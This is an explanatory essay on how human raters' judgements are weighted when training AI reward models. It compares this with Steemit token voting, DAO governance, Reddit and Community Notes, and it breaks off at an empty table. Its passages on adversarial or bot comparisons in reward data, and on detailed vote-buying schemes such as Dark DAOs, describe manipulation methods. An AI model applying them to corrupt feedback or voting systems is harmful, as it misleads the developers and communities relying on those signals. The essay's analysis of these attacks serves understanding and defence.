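# Weighting human raters in AI training: lessons from token voting, Reddit karma and Community Notes

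## How ratings are combined and where rater weights enter

Rater weighting means counting some people's judgements more than others' when combining them into one score. It matters in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model on a large body of text and then adjust it using human judgements of its answers, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree, so someone has to decide how much each judgement counts, or leave it to a default. Online platforms faced this choice earlier. Steemit, a social network that runs on a blockchain, counts a vote in proportion to the coins the voter holds. Reddit gives each account one vote. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

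### From a choice between two answers to a reward model

Reward data are human judgements of model outputs. Most are comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make up one item of reward data.

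A choice is not yet a score. The usual bridge between the two is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden number, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by about 2.2, the answer with the higher reward has a 90% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can be used to estimate how far apart two answers are, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

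A reward model is a neural network that estimates r for any prompt and answer. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, even a small difference in reward can shift a lot of probability from one answer to another, so a minor error in combining judgements may become a large one. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. They use the same Bradley-Terry formula, and weights enter them in the same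 way.

### The weighted loss

Making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising a quantity called the loss. With a weight wᵢ for each rater i, it reads:

Loss = − Σᵢ wᵢ log σ(r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ))

The sum runs over raters, and a rater who has judged many pairs contributes one term per pair, each with the same weight wᵢ. Doubling a rater's weight has the same effect as recording each of their choices twice.

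The usual practice sets every wᵢ to 1, so the weights drop out of the formula. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses this "unweighted baseline" to test its own weights, which apply to single comparisons rather than to people. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), existing methods give every pair the same weight and treat a pair on which five raters split 3 to 2 exactly like one on which they agreed 5 to 0. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weighting each person by multiplying that rater's part of the loss by a reliability score.

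Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B. Nine of them have weight 1 and prefer A. The tenth has weight 20 and prefers B. Writing d for r(A) − r(B), the loss is

−9 log σ(d) − 20 log σ(−d)

and it is smallest where 9(1 − σ(d)) = 20σ(d). That gives σ(d) = 9/29, or about 0.31, and d = ln(9/20), or about −0.80. The reward model now scores B above A, although nine people in ten chose A. With equal weights σ(d) would be 9/10 and d would be ln 9, about 2.20. The weights have replaced A's share of the raters, 90%, with its share of the total weight, 31%. The tenth rater would need a weight of exactly 9 to produce a tie. Only ratios matter here, since multiplying all ten weights by the same number leaves d where it was.

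The difference also affects the language model. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the odds of the model producing A rather than B by e^(βd), where β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. At β = 1, training with equal weights multiplies those odds by 9, and training with unequal weights multiplies them by 0.45. At β = 2, the factors are 81 and about 0.2. In practice, a reward model cannot fit each pair separately because it uses the same parameters for all prompts. A heavily weighted rater can therefore also change the scores on prompts that rater never saw.

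Weighting raters equally is also a choice. It gives more influence to whoever labels more pairs, and it treats raters as interchangeable, so disagreement between them counts as noise around one shared opinion. According to *PEBS* (2026), the result fits the average rater and may match no actual person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people disagree, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which is the average chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. Borda count favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers with strong supporters and strong opponents. Many developers reduce each pair to its majority choice before fitting, and Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the rule to Copeland's,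 which counts how many head-to-head majorities an answer wins. Training a reward model therefore works like holding a vote, and the rater weights determine how much each rater's choices count.

### Where a weight can come from

The simplest way to weight raters is to give every vote equal weight, as Reddit and ordinary reward-model training do. Even studies of other systems tend to treat equality as the ideal. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) analyses Steemit's coin-weighted votes, but defines a post's true worth as the sum of how much each user likes it, from 0 to 1, with every user counting the same. The weakness of equal weighting is that votes are counted by account, so where anyone can open a second account for free, each person is limited to one vote only as long as someone checks identities.

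Blockchain systems tend to weight voters by the tokens they hold. A token is a unit of digital currency or voting rights recorded on a blockchain, and stake-weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the tokens the voter holds or has locked up. Steemit works this way, and *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) reports that most decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote online over shared funds and rules, follow a one-token-one-vote rule. A person who spreads 100 coins over 100 accounts still has 100 coins' worth of votes, so weighting by coins may make fake accounts useless, as Kiayias and colleagues write. But a large balance doesn't show that its owner can tell a good post from a bad one. Some designs also give more votes to people who lock their tokens away for longer.

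Earned standing bases a person's weight on a record of their past contributions. *Designing a Token Economy* (Kivilo, Norta and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reputation-weighted voting and gives Colony, a platform for running DAOs, as an example. It can give people without money a say, but it requires a system for measuring and updating reputation, which attackers can also target. Currynomics, the real-estate token project in the paper's case study, rejected reputation-weighted voting because it needed this extra system. Reddit karma, the score an account earns from other users' votes on its posts and comments, is also earned standing, but it does not multiply the account's own vote. If it did, users would have a stronger reason to collect it by any means available.

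Finally, weights can be based on estimated informativeness. A statistical procedure uses the ratings themselves to estimate how much each rater's judgements reveal about quality, and sets the weight accordingly. Huang and colleagues compare each rater with the other raters, using a technique from 1979. Ghafouri and colleagues compare each rater's scores with one another, and found one person in PRISM who had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Driss and colleagues raise the weight of a comparison if training on it improves predictions on a small set of trusted judgements. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead defines the weight as the probability that a recorded choice reflects the true preference and not its opposite. A weight of 0.5 therefore makes the choice uninformative, and a lower weight reverses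 it.

Such estimates can change results substantially. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is evidence that the weights matter, but it does not by itself show that the new verdicts are better. Consistency can also be a misleading measure of quality. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes how a rater who always votes the party line is highly predictable, so any method that equates predictability with quality will rate that person as reliable.

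### Bridging

Bridging scores an item by the support it gets from people who usually disagree, which doesn't require giving any rater's vote more weight than another's. If 100 people from one political camp call one note helpful, and 40 people from each of two opposed camps call another helpful, a simple count ranks the first note higher, but a bridging score ranks the second higher. *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes Community Notes under its original name, contrasts bridging with the usual ranking by engagement. Its survey data show that the method was better than a non-bridging baseline at picking notes that people of varied politics found helpful.

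Community Notes computes its scores by matrix factorization, a method that models a table of ratings using a few estimated numbers for each rater and each note. A note's score is the part of its ratings that raters' viewpoints don't explain. Goyal and colleagues observe that once viewpoint is accounted for, every rater has equal influence on that score. Their own proposal adds a weight for each rater, so a designer can use this kind of scoring, known as bridging, with or without unequal weights. *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses the word more broadly, for any system that directs people's attention in a way that actually increases understanding and trust across divides. Under that definition, whether a scoring formula counts as bridging depends on its effects.

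### Four failures

Plutocracy is control of outcomes by those who hold the most tokens. In the loss above, it corresponds to a single very large wᵢ. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reports that in DAO decisions, voters who each hold more than 5% of a proposal's total vote together control 76.2% of the voting power. Bennett and colleagues formally define a voting rule as plutocratic if a large holder, after dividing tokens among accounts in the most profitable way, gets votes at least in proportion to those tokens. This includes rules that look moderate on paper but that a rich voter can get around by opening more accounts.

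Collusion means raters coordinating their votes for a private goal, whether or not they are paid. Every colluder may be a real person with an ordinary weight, but collusion violates the assumption that ten votes are ten separate opinions. Vote buying is the most obvious form, and Kivilo and colleagues list it among the dangers of one-token-one-vote.

Bot manipulation is the use of automated accounts to cast votes. It overlaps with the Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by running many accounts that pass for different people. Software makes this easier, but people can also do it by hand. Reward data already have this problem. Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different language models, flagged 10,000 comparisons as the work of bots or adversaries. Driss and colleagues found that mixing such comparisons into human data could harm a reward model, especially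 when there were few human comparisons. In nearly all their tests, learned weights repaired the damage. A Sybil attack and a conspiracy look much alike in the votes alone, because in both a block of accounts votes the same way, but they need different remedies. Identity checks will stop one person from running a hundred accounts, but they won't stop someone from paying a hundred real people for their votes.

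Incentives are distorted when a rater gains by reporting something other than an honest judgement. This can happen without fake accounts or collusion. Authors on Steemit earn money from votes on their posts, so they have a motive to vote for themselves and withhold votes from everyone else. Consensus-based auditing distorts incentives more subtly, because it judges raters by how often they agree with the aggregate outcome. A rater who holds a minority view then does better by guessing what the majority will think, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) found that minority contributors moved towards the majority over time.

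A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kiayias and colleagues note that, by Gibbard's theorem, no non-trivial decentralised system for voting on posts can be strategyproof. How much a dishonest rater can gain, and how easily, remains an open question for any given rule.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models give the firmest but narrowest conclusions. Kiayias and colleagues prove that unless all users hold the same stake, there is some list of posts for which Steemit's rule fails to put the best-liked post on top. The proof does not establish how often such lists occur. Researchers can answer that kind of question from platform records, which are unusually complete on a blockchain because every vote and balance is public. The 76.2% figure comes from such records. It measures how concentrated power is, but it is not evidence that the large holders voted badly or of what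 would have happened under another rule.

To establish cause and effect, researchers need something to vary. In a field experiment they vary it themselves on a live site, for instance by giving randomly chosen posts an extra early vote. Because the choice is random, later differences between those posts and the others are due to that vote. These experiments are limited in scale, since an experimenter can rarely do to a working platform what a determined attacker would. A platform's rule change can serve as a natural experiment. *Auditing the Auditors* uses the adoption of consensus-based auditing, after which controversial topics drew fewer notes than uncontroversial ones. A rule change like this is a large intervention with real stakes, but the news and the user base also change over the same period.

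Simulated attacks provide some of the missing evidence. Goyal and colleagues added coordinated raters to a set of 45 million real Community Notes ratings and measured how far the scores of the targeted notes moved. The researcher chooses the attacker's strategy in such a test, so a good result shows resistance only to that strategy, and real attackers may use another. Studies of reward data come closest to the training of language models, but most of them measure how well a reward model predicts human choices it has not seen, rather than how the finished language model behaves. They also need a set of judgements to test against, and choosing the people who supply those judgements is already a decision about whose ratings count.

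## What formal models show about votes weighted by tokens

Under stake weighting, splitting a holding across many accounts gains no extra votes. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues say DAOs typically issue voting tokens because of this protection against Sybil attacks. The other argument for stake weighting is that if good decisions raise the token's price, the largest holders have the most to gain from voting carefully. Tsoukalas and Falk (2020), in *Token-Weighted Crowdsourcing*, describe this as having skin in the game, and built a model to test whether the incentive works.

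In the model, a post or product has a true quality that nobody sees directly. Each token holder gets a noisy impression of it and votes. The platform averages the votes in proportion to holdings, and everyone's tokens are worth more the closer the average is to the true quality. If all voters are perfectly strategic, the weights don't affect the result. Small holders exaggerate their votes to make up for their low weight, large holders tone theirs down, and the platform reaches the best estimate its members' information allows.

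This no longer holds if even one voter simply reports an honest opinion. If everyone does so, and all are equally well informed, equal weights beat token weights whenever holdings differ, and the gap widens as holdings become more unequal. Averaging cancels out individual errors, and giving one person a heavy weight weakens that effect. With holdings of 1, 1 and 5, three voters' errors cancel only as well as those of 1.8 equally weighted voters would. Token weights can do better if the better-informed people hold more tokens, though not if they hold nearly all of them. In a two-voter example from Tsoukalas and Falk, token weighting did better for only about 40% of the possible splits, and its advantage in those cases tended to be smaller than its disadvantage in the others.

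In this model, large holders put more effort into their votes because their tokens gain more from an accurate result. They would try just as hard if every vote counted equally. The model also assumes that all holders profit from accuracy. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* drops that assumption and studies large holders whose interests conflict with those of small ones, a conflict that lowers the platform's value and slows its growth.

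### Steemit when everyone is honest

Kiayias and colleagues ask a more basic question about Steemit: does its rule put posts in the right order when nobody cheats? They call each user's liking for a post a likability and the total, which they take as the post's true worth, its ideal score. Users take turns over many rounds. At each turn, an honest user looks at the posts near the top of the list, picks the best-liked one that they haven't yet voted for, and votes with a weight w equal to its likability. That vote raises the post's score by

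SP × (a × VP × w + b)

SP, or Steem Power, is the user's stake, which stays fixed. VP is voting power, a reserve that starts at 1. Each vote drains the reserve by the amount in brackets, and the reserve then takes five days to refill from empty to full. On Steem, a is 0.02 and b is 0.0001, so a full-strength vote uses about 2% of a full reserve. People who vote constantly therefore cast weaker and weaker votes.

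The system "t-converges under honesty" if honest voting always ends with the first t posts in order of ideal score, regardless of the list of posts or the order in which people vote. The weakest requirement is t = 1, where only the best-liked post has to finish in its correct place, at the top. By Theorem 1, the result mentioned earlier, Steemit fails even this test for some list of posts if any two users hold different stakes.

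A small example shows how. Three users have stakes of 1, 1 and 5 and judge two posts.

| User | Stake | Liking for post A | Liking for post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Third | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sum of liking | | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Sum of liking × stake | | 3 | 5.6 |

Post A has the higher total liking, but post B wins once each vote is multiplied by the voter's stake. The third user has a stake of 5, though anything above 1.75 would put B ahead. This example simplifies the full model by leaving out the draining reserve, the constant b and the limit on how many posts a user looks at.

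The theorem applies to any difference in stakes, however small, but a small difference may do very little harm. In one of the lists that Kiayias and colleagues use for the proof, only two users like anything. With stakes of 5 and 1, the winning post has an ideal score of 1 and the losing post has 1.4, so the ranking is badly wrong. With stakes of 101 and 100, the scores are 1 and about 1.005, a difference too small to notice. The theorem doesn't measure how unequal the stakes are or whether rich users like different things from everyone else, and the amount of distortion depends on both.

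Equal stakes don't fully solve the problem either. The voting-power reserve, which exists to stop people from voting without limit, takes 2,895 rounds of three seconds, or about 2.4 hours, to refill after a full-strength vote. Voting on a post closes after seven days, which leaves time for 70 full-strength votes. With up to 70 posts, honest voting by users with equal stakes puts the whole list in the right order. With more than 70, the reserve distorts honest votes, and the wrong post can again end up on top. In a simulation with 270 voters and 70 posts, the order came out perfect, but only at the end. With 300 voters and 100 posts, only the first three were correctly ordered.

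### Rings and self-votes

Kiayias and colleagues also simulated dishonest voters. They took 100 honest users and 100 posts, and added a ring of 1 to 100 accounts that voted only for one post. Nobody liked this post, and it started at the bottom of the list. Small rings gained nothing, but when the ring reached about half the number of honest voters, its post jumped to the top.

The jump is probably so sharp largely because of how the simulation is designed. It draws each honest user's liking for a post at random between 0 and 1, so 100 voters give a typical post the equivalent of about 50 full votes, and nearly all posts get between 43 and 57. A ring of 40 therefore leaves its post below almost all the others, while a ring of 60 puts it above them. If some posts were much better than others, the ring's post would presumably climb more gradually as the ring grew.

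In these simulations, even one selfish voter left only a handful of the best posts in the correct order. The measure overstates the damage because it counts down from the top and stops at the first pair in the wrong order, so a single swap near the top looks like almost total failure. Every account had the same stake, but stake multiplies a vote, so one person with a stake of 50 can do what a ring of 50 accounts does. A third of the total stake is then enough to put a post that nobody likes at the top.

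Steemit's users also have a direct financial reason to vote for their own posts. Suppose the platform divides a fixed pool of rewards in proportion to votes, with 75% of each post's reward going to its author and 25% to its curators, the people who voted for it. If a vote moves one coin from the pool to the voter's own post, the voter gets 0.75 as author and up to 0.25 as curator, or about one coin. If the coin goes to someone else's post, the voter gets at most 0.25. Voting for oneself therefore pays about four times as much as voting for another person can. With an even split it would pay about twice as much, and the advantage would disappear only if authors earned nothing.

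A ban on self-votes wouldn't help much, because two authors who vote for each other's posts collect the same amounts, as does one author with two accounts. Owning tokens also does little to restrain a small holder. Someone with 1% of the tokens keeps the whole reward from a self-vote and bears only 1% of any resulting fall in the tokens' value. Finding out how many Steemit users collected these rewards, by hand or with bots, requires the platform's records.

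### Buterin on bribes

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a more general argument in his 2019 essay *On Collusion*, included in his book *Proof of Stake*. He starts with Bihu, a Chinese platform that paid authors according to the tokens behind their upvotes. Suppose a user with n tokens can cast k upvotes a day, each worth n × q to the recipient. A user who upvotes only their own accounts earns n × k × q a day, regardless of what those accounts post. If everybody does this, the platform does nothing except pay its token holders daily interest at a rate of k × q.

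Bihu seems to have expected this, and paid popular posts more per vote, so that people would earn little by scattering votes over their own obscure posts. Buterin objects that such rules favour anyone who can put many votes on one post, whether because they are rich or because they pay others to join in. If rewards grew with the square of the votes, for instance, ten people with ten votes each would earn 1,000 in total by backing ten separate posts and 10,000 by all backing the same one.

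Such payments needn't look like bribes. A "staking pool" can vote with its members' coins and pay them "dividends". An exchange can waive its fees and vote with the coins its customers deposit.

Bribes can also be surprisingly cheap. *Votes as buy orders* gives the example of an attacker who wants 1,000 voters to pass a decision that would cost each of them 100 points. Each voter has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, so voting for the attacker costs that voter one point on average. The attacker offers each voter five points. Everybody accepts, because accepting gains a voter four points on average, even though it also costs each of the other 999 voters one point on average. The attacker spends 5,000 points and gains 20,000, and the voters lose 100,000. Once most people have taken the bribe, there is even less reason to refuse it, because no single vote can change the result.

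### Dark DAOs

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018) explains why votes are hard to buy in ordinary elections. Buying them is usually a crime, a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted, and the seller can't be sure that the buyer will pay. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, removes the last two obstacles. The simplest kind takes a user's coins, votes with them as the buyer wants, and then returns them with the bribe. Hacking Distributed published a working one aimed at CarbonVote, a poll of Ethereum's coin holders. But anyone can look at such a contract and see roughly how many votes it has bought.

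A Dark DAO also buys votes, but in secret. It runs on trusted hardware, processors that can prove to an outsider which program they are running. The seller installs a wallet that provably votes as agreed and provably can't steal the seller's coins, and the buyer's program proves that it will pay. A network of these machines can recruit sellers in secret and act only when it has enough votes, so a failed attempt may leave no trace, and even the organiser may not know how many people have joined. Identity checks don't help against this or any other vote buying. Hacking Distributed concludes that on-chain voting turns into plutocracy whatever the official rule, at least where users create their own voting keys without supervision.

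In 2018 the full version was still a design, and it would have needed a licence from Intel, whose chips it relied on. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, then built a working prototype on the Oasis Sapphire blockchain for attacks on Ethereum DAOs. They also found that the risk of systemic bribery grows as a DAO becomes more decentralised. This fits the bribery example above, because owners lose less by selling their votes when those votes are less likely to decide the outcome. Some vote buying needs no secrecy. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* names LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the platforms that facilitate it.

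One defence against bribery is to make votes impossible to prove. Buterin suggests letting voters secretly replace their voting key, so that a buyer never knows whether a purchased key still works. MACI, a similar voting system, makes it hard to bribe individuals reliably. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a way around this, in which the briber promises to pay every registered voter if the vote goes the way the briber wants, without needing to know how anyone voted.

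In the example with 1,000 voters, secrecy would still help a great deal. Voters who get paid only if the bad decision passes will vote for it only if the payment exceeds the 100 points they lose from the decision. The briber would then have to pay a bare majority more than 50,000 points in total to gain 20,000. The defence fails if a Dark DAO controls the key from the start, and Buterin sees no way to rule that out except by handing out the first keys in person.

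### Sybils or plutocrats

Algebra shows why it is hard to stop both fake accounts and rich voters. Let f(s) be the number of votes that an account with s tokens gets. Splitting a holding between accounts never gains votes if f(s + t) is always at least f(s) + f(t). Pooling two holdings never gains votes if f(s + t) is always at most f(s) + f(t). If both are true, then f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t), and for whole numbers of tokens this means f(s) = s × f(1), which is one token, one vote.

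Bitcoin miners earn rewards in proportion to their computing power. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) prove that if miners care only about their average earnings, this is the only rule that treats them all alike, pays out the whole reward, and lets nobody gain by splitting up or pooling. Sharing the reward by the square root of computing power encourages miners to split, and sharing it by the square encourages them to pool. The theorem is about money, but votes raise the same problem. Any rule that gives large accounts fewer votes per token, with one vote per account as the extreme case, also gives their owners a reason to open more accounts.

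Buterin reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose 10,000 people each get a little value from an author's posts. To persuade them to support the author, the platform must let each of them send the author a dollar while paying much less than a dollar themselves. But then a rich attacker can set up 10,000 fake accounts and have them all send money to another account he owns. A system that counts only coins therefore either fails to reward work that helps many people slightly, or over-rewards rich people who pose as many people.

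Checking identities would stop the fake accounts if the checks were reliable. Buterin doubts they would be, because people already sell accounts in bulk, and he expects criminals and hostile governments to forge official documents if it pays well enough. The attacker can also pay 10,000 real users a cent each instead of faking accounts, which costs $100 and brings in $10,000.

### Square roots and lock-ups

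Quadratic voting is meant to reduce the power of large holders while still taking stakes into account. In one version, an account's votes are the square root of its tokens. In another, people buy votes, and n votes cost n² tokens. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues, 2025) favours the square-root approach as a way to spread power more widely.

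*Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares one token, one vote with square-root weighting, in which a holder's voting weight is the square root of their tokens. Its example has five holders with 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 tokens, who decide by weighted majority. It measures each holder's power with the Banzhaf index, the share of all possible combinations of the other holders' votes in which that holder's vote decides the result. Under one token, one vote, the largest holder has 60% of the tokens and an index of 1, so nobody else has any power. Square-root weighting reduces the largest holder's index to 0.75, but splitting the 600 tokens between two wallets raises it to 0.875.

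A third wallet restores full control, because three wallets of 200 tokens have 42.4 votes between them and the other four holders have 36.8. In general, spreading a holding evenly over k wallets multiplies its votes by √k. If everyone splits their holdings into single-token wallets, each token carries one vote again. Square-root voting therefore works only if the platform can tell who owns which account. A platform that could do that wouldn't need tokens to keep Sybils out.

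Zhang and colleagues also prove that no rule that gives each holder a weight and then applies a threshold can make power exactly proportional to stake in every case. Under one token, one vote, for example, the largest holder had 60% of the tokens but all of the power.

Quadratic voting has another weakness even without fake accounts. According to *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*, the version in which each additional vote costs more is the best way to combine preferences when voters have complete information. When voters are uncertain, it can do worse than linear voting, because the rising price discourages better-informed people from fully expressing what they know. Which rule is better depends on how tokens and information are distributed among voters.

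Time-locked voting gives more votes to people who commit their tokens for longer. If votes equal tokens multiplied by years locked, splitting still gains nothing, but large holders keep their advantage. The users with stakes of 1, 1 and 5 have votes in that ratio if they all lock for the same time, and each small holder can match the large one only by locking for five times as long. A lock might deter someone from buying tokens, swinging a vote and selling them again, though Buterin argues that it doesn't. An attacker can borrow the tokens, using other coins as security, and return them after the vote without risking a fall in their price. The loan has to last as long as the lock, so a long lock should at least increase the interest. A receipt can also make locked tokens tradable again. Hacking Distributed's vote-buying contract issues one for each coin it holds, and the seller can immediately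 pass it on to someone who doesn't care about the vote.

*Moving beyond coin voting governance* (Buterin, 2021) discusses other solutions: limiting what votes can decide, basing votes on something other than coins, and making voters bear the consequences of their choices. *On Collusion* gives an example of the last. Anyone can vote a post up or down, and a moderation panel reviews a small random sample of posts, in which those with more votes are more likely to be included. Voters earn a reward if they agreed with the panel and pay a penalty if they disagreed. A briber would then also have to cover the voters' expected penalties. But Buterin admits that this only extends the reach of a panel that people must already trust to judge well.

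## What the records of token-weighted platforms show

Steemit is a good test of these predictions because its public records include votes, payments, and loans of voting power. Researchers have used them to find out who bought votes, who supplied the voting power, and what happened when the rules changed. Newer evidence comes from DAOs and Polymarket, a betting site that settles disputed bets by a token vote.

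### How Steemit pays people to vote

To vote with any weight, a Steemit user locks up STEEM, the platform's coin, and gets the same amount of Steem Power. Once the user starts to unlock them, the coins come back in 13 equal weekly portions. In August 2018 the blockchain issued about 53,800 new STEEM a day to the reward pool, worth roughly $135,000 at that year's typical price. Steemit never formally published the details of its reward system, so Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked them out from the source code.

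Early voters got more of the curators' 25% of a post's reward than late ones. If a vote raised a post's total from b to b + v, and the post finished with a total of T, the voter's share was

(√(b + v) − √b) / √T

Suppose four people with equal stakes vote for a Steemit post one after another. The first gets 50% of the money set aside for voters, the second 21%, the third 16% and the fourth 13%. Voters therefore earn the most by voting early for posts that other people will vote for later. To discourage instant voting, Steemit cut the payment for votes cast in a post's first 30 minutes. A vote after one minute earned a thirtieth of its share, and the author got the rest.

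Li and Palanisamy plotted the weight of votes against time since publication and found two peaks, one at six seconds and the other at 1,803 seconds, just after the 30-minute penalty ended. Nobody can read a blog post in six seconds, so the votes in the first peak must have come mostly from software, or from people who voted as soon as they saw the author's name. Small token holders mostly ignored the timing, while larger ones contributed more to both peaks. Someone who votes that fast hasn't judged the post, though a fast vote for a popular author may still be a reasonable guess about quality.

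Steemit also lets users lend their Steem Power to another account, which it calls delegation. A user who owns 100 units, lends out 50 and borrows 30 has a voting weight of 80. The lender still owns the coins and bears the loss if bad voting lowers their value. The borrower can vote with a large stake while risking almost nothing, which undermines the argument that stake-weighted voters have their own money at risk.

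### Bought votes and rented stake

Li and Palanisamy collected 539 million operations, which are recorded actions such as posts, votes and coin transfers, made by 1.12 million users from March 2016 to August 2018. To find bought votes, they looked for transfers whose attached message contained only a link to a recent post by the sender. They counted a transfer as a suspected purchase from a bot if the recipient then voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

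About 5 million of the 18.2 million transfers contained only a link, and 2.9 million of those (16.17% of all transfers) led to a matching vote. The busiest seller made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 per trade.

The 16% figure is a share of payments, not votes. Users cast more than 21 million votes in August 2018 alone, so bought votes were a small minority by number. They probably had more influence than their number suggests, because the sellers voted with large stakes. But the 16% figure doesn't measure how much of the reward pool they redirected.

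The method is better at detecting sales than at detecting bots, because a person who sold votes by hand would leave the same traces as a program. The method also misses sellers who took payment in another currency, which Li and Palanisamy expected smarter bots to do. Still, most of the suspected sellers in an example network they plotted had names containing words such as "boost", "promote", "whale" or "upvote", so they weren't hiding what they did.

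The sellers borrowed much of their voting power from large holders. Most of the 30 highest-earning suspected bots regularly paid rent to several lenders, the largest of whom earned more than $1.5 million this way. The holder earns money without reading any posts, the bot keeps a margin, and the buyer gets a larger share of the reward pool at other authors' expense. Buterin's example of a staking pool that pays its members "dividends" is much the same arrangement.

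Mishra, in *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion*, found that Steemit authors who bought votes earned $29 a week more than those who didn't. Productive authors gained the most, while the least productive may have lost money after paying for the votes. Buying votes may not account for the whole difference, because people who take Steemit seriously as a source of income may be both more likely to buy votes and better at earning rewards without buying votes.

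Mishra also found that vote buyers stayed on the platform longer than other authors but gradually contributed less, and that as more authors bought votes, the overall quality of posts and the platform's market value fell. The finding about quality is the hardest to establish from such records, because the blockchain has no independent measure of quality, only the votes that people were buying. A researcher has to use some substitute for quality, and the result depends on how good the substitute is. A cryptocurrency's market value also moves with the rest of the market. Li and Palanisamy found, for example, that STEEM's price rose at the same times as Bitcoin's.

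### Downvotes as a defence

Steemit users can also downvote a post, which lowers its score and leaves more of the pool for other posts. Voters earned nothing for doing this. Until August 2019, downvotes also came out of the same reserve as upvotes, so someone who downvoted a bought post gave up money they could have earned by upvoting another one, while everyone else shared the benefit.

Few people downvoted often. *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that from April 2016 to March 2020, about 46% of downvoters cast only one downvote, 83% cast no more than ten, and 3.55% cast more than 100. About 14% of those who cast more than 100 were suspected bots, compared with 2.6% of all downvoters.

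Those bot figures depend on a very rough rule. Sun and colleagues treated an account as a suspected bot if its name consisted of a word and a number, like "cheetah01". The rule would miss a bot called "upvote" and flag a person who added their birth year to their name. It also doesn't distinguish harmful bots from useful ones, such as a program that downvotes spam.

About 9% of downvotes were between pairs of users who had downvoted each other. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may have been retaliation, and some probably were, but two people can dislike each other's posts without wanting revenge. When the researchers checked individual cases by hand, mutual downvotes didn't always follow the expected pattern. A retaliation rate based only on mutual downvotes would also miss people who retaliated from a second account. The study found no sign that downvoters were targeting particular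 topics.

### The downvote pool of August 2019

On 27 August 2019, Steem, the blockchain that Steemit runs on, gave every user a separate allowance for downvotes, equal to a quarter of their normal voting reserve, or about two and a half full-strength downvotes a day. The change was meant to get users to downvote abusive posts more often, because these downvotes would not use up their normal reserve.

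In *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) treated the change as a natural experiment. They used regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the trend in an activity before and after a known date and measures any sudden jump between the two. If nothing else changed at that moment, the jump is the effect of the policy.

Bots cast fewer upvotes after the change, and users sent them less money. Both falls were statistically significant. The voting power users lent to bots did not change significantly. There were also signs of harm. Human users cast fewer upvotes, the total number of posts and comments fell, and more users downvoted each other. Li and colleagues think people became hesitant to post and interact because they were getting more negative feedback, and that some of the new downvotes were retaliation.

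But the downvote pool was part of Steem's 21st hard fork, a software upgrade that changed a lot else on the same day. Steemit's announcement, *HF21*, described the pool as one of three changes that together would make buying votes and voting for oneself less profitable than finding good posts. The other two were a new reward formula and a larger share for curators. The upgrade also moved a tenth of all newly issued coins from the reward pool to a development fund.

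Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* reports that curators' share of the reward rose from 25% to 50%, and authors' share fell from 75% to 50%. Posts that would have earned less than 20 STEEM under the old formula would earn less under the new one, and posts above that level would earn more.

The table shows what each change would probably have done by itself.

| Change | Probable effect on vote buying | Probable effect on human activity |
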